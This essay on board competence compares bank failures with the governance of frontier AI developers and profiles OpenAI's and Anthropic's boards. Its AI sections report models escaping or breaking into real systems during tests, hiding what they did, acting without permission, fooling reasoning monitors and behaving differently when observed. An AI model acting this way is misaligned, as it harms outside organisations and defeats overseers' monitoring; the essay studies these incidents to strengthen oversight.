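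In *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the UK's financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, held the bank's board ultimately responsible for the collapse and found that it "lacked sufficient experience and knowledge of banking". None of its non-executives had experience of corporate banking, according to a summary by the education charity Advance HE, although the corporate division made many of the riskiest loans. New non-executives received a poor induction, and the bank had no systematic way of keeping directors up to date.

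According to the full report, available from the Bank of England, only one of the audit committee's six members had ever worked in the operations of a bank, and he didn't join until 2007. The committee's chair came from the insurance industry.

The bank's first group risk director told investigators that nearly every report to the board on the corporate division until early 2008 described a "steadily improving business". Papers for the audit committee gave the impression that management had found every problem and was dealing with it, and the committee's minutes repeated this.

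Directors needed no knowledge of banking to recognise some of the warning signs. In 2007, the bank's internal auditors rated a project to meet new capital rules "red" for eight months in a row, and the committee's minutes record almost no complaint. A reader could see how long this had gone on only by going back through earlier minutes, so a director mainly needed a good memory to notice the problem, as with the missing guarantees at Centro.

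HBOS also shows how relying on management can fail. The bank had three group risk directors in three years, and none of them was a risk specialist. The investigators accepted that a group risk director could manage without deep technical knowledge if experts supported them. But the bank's three most senior and qualified risk managers had all left by the end of 2005. The group risk function had no veto over decisions, and a risk committee meant to cover the whole group met only once.

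A board evaluation might have picked up some of this. HBOS's annual reports stated that the board had evaluated itself, but investigators found no evidence that it did so in 2005, 2006 or 2007, according to the Corporate Law and Governance blog's *UK: PRA/FCA review into failure of HBOS* (2015). An outside observer might still have missed the problem, since the accounting firm KPMG attended some of the committee meetings and thought the non-executives challenged management well.

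A collective test would have revealed the gap at HBOS only if it had been specific. The board would have failed a test that required a non-executive with experience of corporate lending. It would probably have passed if the executives had also counted, because they ran the bank. Under a broad category such as "financial services", the audit chair's career in insurance would have counted as relevant experience.

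Even a fairly modest individual test would probably have caught several non-executives who didn't know enough about how a bank lends and funds itself. One aim of the merger was to make the bank less dependent on financial markets, but the bank became more dependent on them. A director who understood why that mattered could have asked about it every year, even without knowing how to value a loan.

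Either test would have needed someone willing to enforce it. The regulators found that their predecessor, the FSA, had relied too heavily on the competence of banks' senior managers without testing it enough.

The shortage of bankers on HBOS's board does not by itself explain the bank's failure, because many banks with similar boards survived. The composition of HBOS's board was typical for a large UK bank at the time, according to MinterEllison's *Governance lessons from the new report on HBOS's demise*. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) covers 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks from 2000 to 2020. At the median bank, only one of seven outside directors had ever held a management job in a bank. Investigators of a bank failure are therefore likely to find a board with little banking experience, whether or not that contributed to the failure.

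### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The customers, many of them technology companies, rushed to withdraw their deposits.

The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that the board "failed to oversee senior leadership and hold them accountable". Ferreira and colleagues note that several commentators blamed the directors' lack of banking expertise. In 2020, only 17% of outside directors at US banks had banking experience, compared with 24% elsewhere, so a shortage of bankers on its board would not have been unusual.

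The board also received poor information. According to the Federal Reserve's review, management's updates didn't properly highlight the bank's difficulty in raising cash until November 2022, about four months before it failed. When the bank's models showed too much interest rate risk, management changed the assumptions, which made the risk look smaller.

Any director with even basic competence in banking should have understood the central danger. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about 24% of its market value if interest rates on similar bonds rise to 4.5%. The bank can get its money back in full by holding the bond until it matures, but only if depositors don't ask for theirs first. A director could have asked what would happen if many customers left at once.

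The change of assumptions was harder to catch. A non-specialist would have taken the new results to mean that the risk had shrunk. Someone who had managed a bank's bonds and deposits would have been more likely to ask whether the bank itself had changed or only the model. A collective test that required such a person among the non-executives could therefore have helped where a competence bar would not. The same thing could happen at an AI developer if a model failed a safety test and management changed the test, then reported a pass.

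Neither kind of director could have acted on a problem they hadn't heard about. The bank's supervisors provided little protection because they didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and did too little about the weaknesses they found.

### When outsiders bear the worst of the risk

The studies give some support to requiring relevant expertise, but none compares an individual test with a collective one. To do that, researchers would have to record the lowest and highest levels of knowledge on each board, and how many directors reached a useful minimum. The failures of HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank fit a combined rule best, because each board missed some problems that called for a specialist and others that an attentive non-specialist could have noticed. But two cases are weak evidence for any rule, especially since investigators examined them because the banks failed.

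The evidence is even weaker for AI developers, because researchers who study banks mostly measure what happens to the bank. A bank that makes bad loans loses money itself, even if an insurer or taxpayers bear part of the loss. An AI developer might lose very little after releasing a model that helped criminals attack hospitals, if courts could not connect the attacks to the model or the law did not make the company pay. Its profits and share price would then be almost useless for judging how well its board had overseen safety.

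The worst accidents are also too rare to study in this way. If each of ten AI developers had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 61% chance that none of them caused one in five years. In that case, researchers would have no failures to compare, even though the risk was far too high for society to accept.

Researchers could instead study smaller events, such as thefts of company secrets, skipped safety tests, or models that a company had to withdraw. They could compare how often these happened before and after a safety specialist joined the board. Counts of self-reported incidents could be misleading, because a board with a good specialist may find more of them. It would be better for an outside auditor to count the incidents at every company by the same method.

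Until such studies exist, an AI developer has to choose its rule mostly by reasoning about how boards fail. The bank research suggests requiring experience in finding dangerous capabilities or defending models against theft, rather than expertise in "AI" generally. The broader wording would let the company appoint people who understand the risks and are paid to take them, many of whom the narrower wording would exclude. The company could also explicitly assign the director appointed under this rule to report to the board on how each release might harm people outside the company.

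## What knowledge the decisions of a frontier AI developer require

A company can only work out what experience its directors need once it knows what they will have to decide. In 2026, leading AI developers had to decide whether to release a model, how to contain their tests, how much of their own research to hand over to AI, and how much computing power to commit to years in advance. Management usually proposes a course of action on each of these, and the board may do no more than review it. Directors who don't understand a proposal well enough to question it will probably approve it.

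### Releasing or withholding a model

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

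Any director should understand that a model can become more useful and less safe at the same time. They should also know what standard the model had to meet and whether the company set it before seeing the results. Withholding a model from release doesn't remove the danger if employees keep using it, so a director should ask what happens to the model after that decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, likewise said in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that development had to be safe inside the company as well as when a model reaches users.

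A model that never misbehaves in *n* test runs could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At any higher rate, *n* runs would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The table applies this to a model that carries out 10 million tasks a day, an invented figure.

| Test runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
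|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10,000 |

Directors don't need to know the formula, but they should all know to ask how many runs the testers did.

The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Judging that takes a specialist who knows how testers try to catch a model lying and how often models recognise a test. Specialists can also help when the evidence is inconclusive. In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was then preparing, had reached the threshold for critical cyber capabilities in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Any director should notice that this differs from finding that the model had those capabilities, but a specialist could tell the board which further tests might settle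 the question and how long they would take.

### Protecting systems and containing tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up built by an outside partner left them connected.

A director who read only the July report would have got the wrong explanation of the incidents. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning suggested that they thought they were attacking a simulation. By September, a closer analysis had led Anthropic to conclude that the models were misaligned, meaning they behaved in ways their developer didn't intend. The models had explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and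 had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

A board with only one kind of technical specialist might have missed part of the problem. A security engineer would ask why the tests were connected to the internet. An alignment researcher, who studies how to make AI behave as its developers intend, would ask why the models continued after they detected signs that the targets were real. Isolating the tests properly would have prevented the harm, but the models would have been just as likely to continue despite such signs in the future.

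Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Any director can understand the danger. If a barrier fails in one test in 1,000 and the company runs 10,000 tests, it should expect about ten failures. If a second barrier fails equally rarely and independently, the chance that both fail together in any of the 10,000 tests is about 1%. But two barriers that one engineer set up from the same template may well fail together, and it takes a specialist to spot that.

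Better configuration wouldn't solve the whole problem either. As Anthropic's post notes, OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

Protection also costs money. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had paused most new features. A security specialist can tell the board what a change like that would protect, but the board also has to weigh the sales the company might lose. The security specialist and the directors who understand sales therefore need to follow each other's arguments.

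### Letting AI do more of the research

A board can easily miss the decision to let AI do more of the company's AI development, because it has no launch date. Employees let AI agents write some of the company's code, then most of it, then run experiments that shape the next model. Each step may look too small to take to the board, but together they could add up to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better versions of itself. OpenAI reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for "extreme caution" over this possibility and over the rapid rise of machine intelligence generally.

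Anthropic found that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual access controls and monitoring. It was also creating training environments, the exercises in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed warnings from the automated checks as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

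Any director can understand how AI agents' work can outgrow human review. Suppose agents make 400 changes to a company's code each day, and engineers have time to check 200. If the agents' output quadruples and the engineers can still check only 200, the share they check falls from 50% to 12.5%. A director should ask for that share regularly, along with a list of the tasks agents have started to do unsupervised. Directors should also understand that a flawed model could pass its flaws on to a successor it helps to train.

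It takes a specialist to judge whether automated monitors can make up for the missing human checks. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after it has acted, and found that they would have missed its most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the systems were simulated. A specialist would ask whether the same argument could mislead both an agent and its monitor, but a director with no technical experience might be reassured to hear that a monitor reads everything the agents write.

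OpenAI has added some formal checkpoints to this process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and the company says an alignment evaluation can block a model before employees start using it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company, and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. A board could use checkpoints like these to make the decision visible, by requiring management to return to the board before the company starts using a much stronger model internally.

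### Committing to years of computing costs

A hypothetical AI developer has signed contracts to spend $600 billion on computing over ten years. Its revenue is $12 billion a quarter, so the commitments equal 12.5 years of revenue at that rate. But if revenue is doubling every year, whether the commitments are reckless or sensible depends mostly on how long that growth can last.

Any director should be able to ask how much the company owes each year under its contracts for computing power, how much of that it could cancel, and what growth management is counting on. A finance specialist should check the answers, because contracts can include minimum payments or guarantees that are missing from a summary. Someone with technical experience should judge whether the company will need so much computing power, and how soon newer chips will make the hardware obsolete. Short contracts can also be risky,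 because a company that rents computing power for a few months at a time may pay more for it and may not get enough when demand is high.

Large commitments can also make it harder to withhold a model later. If the company in the example paid the $600 billion evenly over the ten years, it would owe $15 billion every three months, more than its current revenue. A board that wanted to delay a model for three months would have to make that payment without revenue from the model. Directors appointed for their knowledge of safety therefore need to understand the contracts before the board approves them, while the company can still negotiate the right to reduce or postpone payments.

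### How the work differs from overseeing a bank

Most of the competence rules described so far come from banking and insurance, where directors can usually measure the company against a standard set by others. A regulator tells a bank how much capital to hold, so even a director who couldn't calculate the requirement can ask whether the bank meets it. AI developers largely write their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the assessment of 12 AI companies, found that these thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

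OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence about a system's risks. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal it is working towards, and concedes that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The lack of settled standards favours having some directors with deep expertise, because somebody on the board has to judge whether the standard being used is any good.

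Rapid change also makes deep expertise more valuable, as long as it is recent. A banker who has lived through two recessions has seen how loans go bad, but nobody has comparable experience of a model more capable than any before it. The best substitute is someone who has recently tested the models that came just before. Evidence about an AI model is also harder to interpret than evidence about a loan, because the model might perform better when it is being observed.

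The possibility of irreversible harm to outsiders is a reason to require a minimum level of knowledge from every director. A specialist can estimate the chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but has no special authority on what chance is acceptable. Each director has to form a view on that, which requires understanding the estimate and its uncertainty. The possibility of irreversible harm is also a reason to add specialists, because a missed error could do more damage. I think it is a stronger reason for the minimum, because adding specialists wouldn't settle how much risk the company may impose on other people.

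Disagreement among specialists is probably the best argument for a common minimum of knowledge among directors. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had said its safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies differed less than this suggests, since Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But a director who heard only one company's experts would have got a one-sided picture.

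Experts can also agree on what happened and disagree about what it means. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.

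A director with a basic understanding of testing can see that if better training explains the improvement, the results are evidence that the newer models are safer, but if the models recognised the test, the results are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Directors who couldn't follow the dispute would have to decide which expert to believe by reputation. The board is also less likely to hear about the dispute at all if its specialists all come from the same company.

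### What laws and codes ask of AI boards

The main laws on frontier AI deal much more with developers' documents than with their directors. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework for managing serious risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also concentrates on written safety plans and incident reports.

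None of the three, as adopted in 2025, appears to set a competence test for directors. The EU Code comes closest. Companies that follow it must define who oversees, manages and checks serious risks, and may assign oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money and information. But a company could do all this with a committee whose members couldn't interpret a safety report.

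SB 53 might still help enforce a competence rule that a company writes into its own framework, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates that framework. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to leave such a rule out.

Directors need some legal knowledge just to read a frontier AI developer's safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements, while its older *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. A director who hears that a model poses no catastrophic risk should ask which definition management is using.

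A late-2026 proposal from OpenAI would change what boards have to decide, but not who sits on them. Developers would agree on shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a company would show that it was ready to pass it. Without those details, boards that adopted the idea would have to judge for themselves what evidence was good enough.

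The companies' own frameworks do little to fill the gap. The December 2025 assessment scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, and the overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Its count of three companies with oversight by a board-level risk committee is generous, because one of them, Anthropic, scored only 25% on that criterion. Anthropic's board received safety reports but had no designated risk committee. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. These scores measure written commitments, so a board may do better or worse in practice. They also depend on a committee's powers rather than its members' knowledge.

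The assessment suggests that companies could improve quickly. A company that adopted the best governance practice of each of its peers would have scored 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%. This gap was the largest in the four areas assessed, possibly because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while the science of measuring AI risks is still developing. An AI developer could copy a bank's competence rule without waiting for better safety tests.

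### A mandatory committee of safety experts

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) make the most specific proposal about who should sit on an AI company's board. They want US states to amend their corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety, with three independent directors who are all AI safety experts. The experts could come from universities, AI laboratories or elsewhere in the private sector. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular safety audits and take advice from experts inside and outside the company.

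Fan and Nguyen model their AI committee on the audit committee of a listed company. They say an audit committee must include at least one financial expert, but the rule they cite only requires a company to disclose whether it has one and, if it doesn't, explain why. Their AI committee would be much more demanding, because every member would have to be an expert. They admit that it would impose costs on companies that need their money to compete, but think safety is important enough to justify them.

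The proposal would guarantee that some directors have deep expertise but set no minimum for the rest of the board. On a board of seven, the three experts would need one more vote for a majority. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents the investors who fund start-ups, could publish a list of candidates. Investors with money in these companies have an interest in who oversees them, so a university or public body would be a better choice. Fan and Nguyen hope that the committee would protect humanity's interests, but they describe its task as understanding AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation", so a law would need to state that the committee must also consider harm to outsiders.

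The term "AI safety expert" is too broad for the work the committee would do. Three alignment researchers could have questioned the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra very well but might have missed the weakness in Anthropic's test environments. A better requirement would be one member who has tested models for deception and dangerous capabilities, one who has defended valuable systems against skilled attackers, and one who has monitored AI agents doing technical work. They should know enough about each other's fields to argue about them.

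None of the three would need to be a finance specialist, but the committee should review large computing contracts before the board approves them. It could then ask how long the company could withhold a model and still make its payments.

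## How OpenAI and Anthropic have composed their boards

OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to the committee that Fan and Nguyen propose. It has put two AI safety researchers on a committee that can stop a release, and has filled most of its other seats with people from business, finance and government. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and it has mainly chosen people who have run large companies.

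### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. Each has its own board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, notes that only the Foundation can appoint these directors but it isn't the only one that can dismiss them.

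The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company have nearly the same members. OpenAI's page lists eight Foundation directors, and three more have joined since July, making 11. Nine of them also vote on the company's board: Bret Taylor (who chairs both), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are non-voting observers on the company's board.

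OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". But the overlap makes the Foundation a weaker check on the company than its legal powers suggest. If the Foundation considered replacing the company's whole board, nine of the 11 people voting would be deciding about their own seats.

As part of the restructuring it announced in October 2025, OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would leave the company's board within a year and become an observer, as Kolter had. Christiano seems to fill that role, but he joined as a new director about seven weeks before the deadline, so nobody already on the company's board had to give up a vote.

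### A committee with power over releases

Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation but oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the main public explanation for abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee had to use this power.

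Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he joined the board in 2024, OpenAI cited his research on AI safety and on automated ways to test how well models withstand manipulation. He also co-founded and advises Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and holds a post at the engineering firm Bosch, according to Datadog's *Zico Kolter*. He is unusually well qualified to question safety tests. But AI developers are likely customers for Gray Swan, so OpenAI should disclose any business it does with the company. Kolter's other jobs must also limit the time he can give to one of the most demanding committee posts in the industry.

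The committee solves part of a problem with the hypothetical boards described earlier, where specialists could explain a danger clearly and still lose the vote. Two specialists on a committee of five would need only one more vote to stop a release, without first having to persuade a board of bankers. OpenAI names only the committee's chair on its structure page, so the committee's current size is unclear. In 2024 its members included Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, who would add security expertise that AI researchers may lack.

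The two AI safety specialists have no vote on the company's own board, so they can't vote on computing contracts, the chief executive's pay or the safety teams' budget, each of which can affect how carefully OpenAI tests its models. They can take part in the discussion, which has some value because the experiments on group decisions found that facts known to only one person often go unmentioned. But none of the nine voting members has had a career in AI safety.

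A strong committee can also make the other directors less attentive, because a banker who knows that Kolter and Christiano have examined a model may see little reason to read the safety report.

Outsiders have little information for judging the committee's work. In September, OpenAI faced renewed scrutiny after its AI agents had broken into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Сизов reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and that OpenAI didn't respond to a question about his view of its approach to safety. He may have pressed management hard in private, but outsiders can't tell whether a committee is strict or lenient if it never reports its conclusions.

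### Two bankers and a safety researcher

In July 2026, Vélez and Vince joined both of OpenAI's boards. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince runs BNY, a financial services company, and spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his jobs included chief risk officer and treasurer. Taylor said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that the two had used technology to "reshape financial services and expand opportunity at global scale".

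Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, gives a simpler explanation: OpenAI may go public as soon as 2027 and wants directors whom investors will trust. The two explanations are compatible, and OpenAI's spending commitments also give it good reason to want people who understand debt and long contracts. But the board already included Ogunlesi, whom OpenAI (2025) chose for his expertise in infrastructure and finance, so the new directors added to expertise it already had.

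Vince's years as a chief risk officer may be the most useful experience in either biography. Someone who has done that job should know how a warning from the people who find a problem can fail to reach the directors who could act on it. The research on US banks suggests some caution, since large banks with more financial experts on their boards did worse in the 2008 crisis.

Christiano's appointment followed in September. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation said he would be only an observer at the company. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has worked on testing advanced models at the US government's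 Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He adds that his decision is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

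Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these numbers are personal beliefs and don't come from a precise model. That works out to about 6% in each of the second and third years. A director with no grounding in AI would struggle to tell whether a colleague who gives such figures is being alarmist, and might well ignore the figures or accept them without question.

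Christiano appears fairly independent of OpenAI's management. He left the company five years before joining the Foundation's board, while the draft EU guidelines for banks presume that a former senior employee lacks independence for three years after leaving. He has also publicly criticised the company. However, his appointment gives OpenAI some expertise that the government loses, because in his government role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models.

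Kolter now has a colleague who can confirm that a technical worry is reasonable. But both are machine-learning researchers, so they probably overlook some of the same problems.

### Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic has one board, with seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists who elected each director as of 7 October.

| Seats | Who elected them | Directors |
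|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president |
| 1 | Preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi |
| 4 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, explains how voting would work after the sale. The trust elects a majority of the board's authorised members. For the other seats, a company belonging to the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes. If the founders agree among themselves, they can choose all the remaining directors, even if every public shareholder votes against them.

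The vacancy dates from May, when Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, resigned from the board. Narasimhan's appointment had only recently given the trust's directors a majority. Without Kreps, they hold three of the six filled seats. Under the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood in early October, the chief executive normally breaks a tie. If the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter, unless he had a conflict of interest. One resignation had therefore removed the final say that the structure was designed to give independent directors. The post on LessWrong urges the trust to fill the seat.

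The seat may still be empty, since Anthropic's *Announcements* list no new director or trustee between the October filing and 10 November, when the company began presenting its shares to investors.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They choose directors and advise the company's leaders on decisions involving AI's risks and effects on society. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The agreement governing the trust was not public as of early October.

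Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the four trustees:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October

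A fifth seat has been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Moves like this can weaken a trust's independence even if the departing trustee behaved impeccably, because the remaining trustees learn that the company might offer them a job too. Requiring former trustees to wait a few years before working for Anthropic would remove most of their incentive to please the company.

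In its October filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise (organisations that pursue a social purpose). This standard applies to the trustees as a group, and they meet it in three of the four fields. Shah covers social enterprise, Fontaine national security and Bernanke public policy. None of the four trustees has a published record of AI safety research. Christiano, one of the original trustees in 2023, had one, but he left the following year for his government job.

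### The companies' reasons and the critics

Anthropic tends to justify an appointment by comparing the person's earlier work with the problem the company faces. Daniela Amodei said Narasimhan had spent years getting "powerful new technology to people safely and at scale", according to Anthropic. When Bernanke joined the trust, she said his judgement would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies (Anthropic, 2026). She praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field.

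These are good reasons to want all three people, but none concerns detecting deception in a model or protecting its weights from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The published biographies support that judgement. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, calls Bernanke a heavyweight but notes that critics still question the structure he was joining.

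Stubbs comes closest to filling the gap. He uses AI in his research every day, has written about the difficulty of reproducing AI-assisted results, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) adds that he advised Harvard's largest faculty on generative AI and helped it get access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude. After decades of arguing about measurement error as a physicist, he could probably learn to read a capability test quickly. He would then meet the minimum for a director, but would not be a specialist in AI safety.

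In fairness to Anthropic, the trust's main job is to pick directors, not to review safety tests, and people who have run a central bank or a large health charity have picked many senior colleagues. But trustees who know little about AI safety would have the same trouble choosing a specialist that directors have choosing an adviser, and asking the founders for help would defeat the purpose of an independent trust. They also seem less likely to notice that the board needs a specialist. The trust's three current appointees have all been senior executives of large companies.

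Other critics think the trust has too little power. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule it if they have the employees on their side, and the trust would control Anthropic only once enough founders had left. If so, the trustees' expertise matters less today than it eventually will. Kahn reports the opposite complaint from critics who say the trust and the founders' extra votes together leave ordinary shareholders with little say. That is a serious objection for investors, but limiting shareholders' influence may be good for safety, since they bear only part of the harm that a dangerous model could do.

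### What the founders' knowledge can't replace

If executives counted, Anthropic's board would have plenty of knowledge about AI safety, and more voting members with that knowledge than the board of OpenAI's company. Dario Amodei is an AI researcher who led research at OpenAI, and Daniela Amodei managed safety and policy teams there. According to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, all seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020. Altman, the only executive on OpenAI's boards, has a background mainly in business.

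A chief executive who understands safety is hard for managers to mislead about a test and can stop a dangerous project before it reaches the board. For day-to-day safety, this may well matter more than anything a non-executive director does in a few weeks a year.

It doesn't help the board check the chief executive, though. If Dario Amodei proposes a release and the other directors ask whether the evidence is good enough, he is the person best qualified to answer. Separate criteria for non-executives, as in the draft EU guidelines for banks, avoid this problem. The incidents in which Claude broke into real systems show why a second opinion is useful. An independent alignment researcher on the board might have challenged Anthropic's first account of them in July, before the company revised it in September.

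The founders also have strong reasons to press ahead. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. People who believe that could assess the evidence on a risky model honestly and still give speed too much weight.

### Both companies on the four fields

The table rates every director's experience in the four fields used so far, based only on published biographies. "Extensive" means years of responsible work in the field. "Some" means work that should have taught the director enough to follow a discussion of it. A director may still know something about a field that appears in neither column, because a biography can't rule that out.

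| Director | Background | Extensive | Some |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, both boards** | | | |
| Altman (executive) | Chief executive of OpenAI | Commerce | AI, policy |
| Taylor | Runs Sierra, which sells AI agents | Commerce | AI |
| D'Angelo | Runs Quora, which offers access to chatbots | Commerce | AI |
| Desmond-Hellmann | Cancer doctor, former head of the Gates Foundation | | Commerce, policy |
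| Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Security, policy | |
| Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor, former lawyer | Commerce | Policy and law |
| Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Policy and law | Commerce |
| Vélez | Founder of Nubank | Commerce | Policy |
| Vince | Head of BNY | Commerce | Policy |
| **OpenAI Foundation only** | | | |
| Kolter | Machine-learning professor | AI | Security |
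| Christiano | Alignment researcher, government adviser | AI | Policy |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Dario Amodei (executive) | AI researcher, chief executive | AI, commerce | Policy |
| Daniela Amodei (executive) | President, former manager at OpenAI | Commerce | AI, policy |
| Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | Commerce | |
| Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Commerce | |
| Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft, former White House official | Commerce, policy | |
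| Narasimhan | Head of Novartis | Commerce | Policy |

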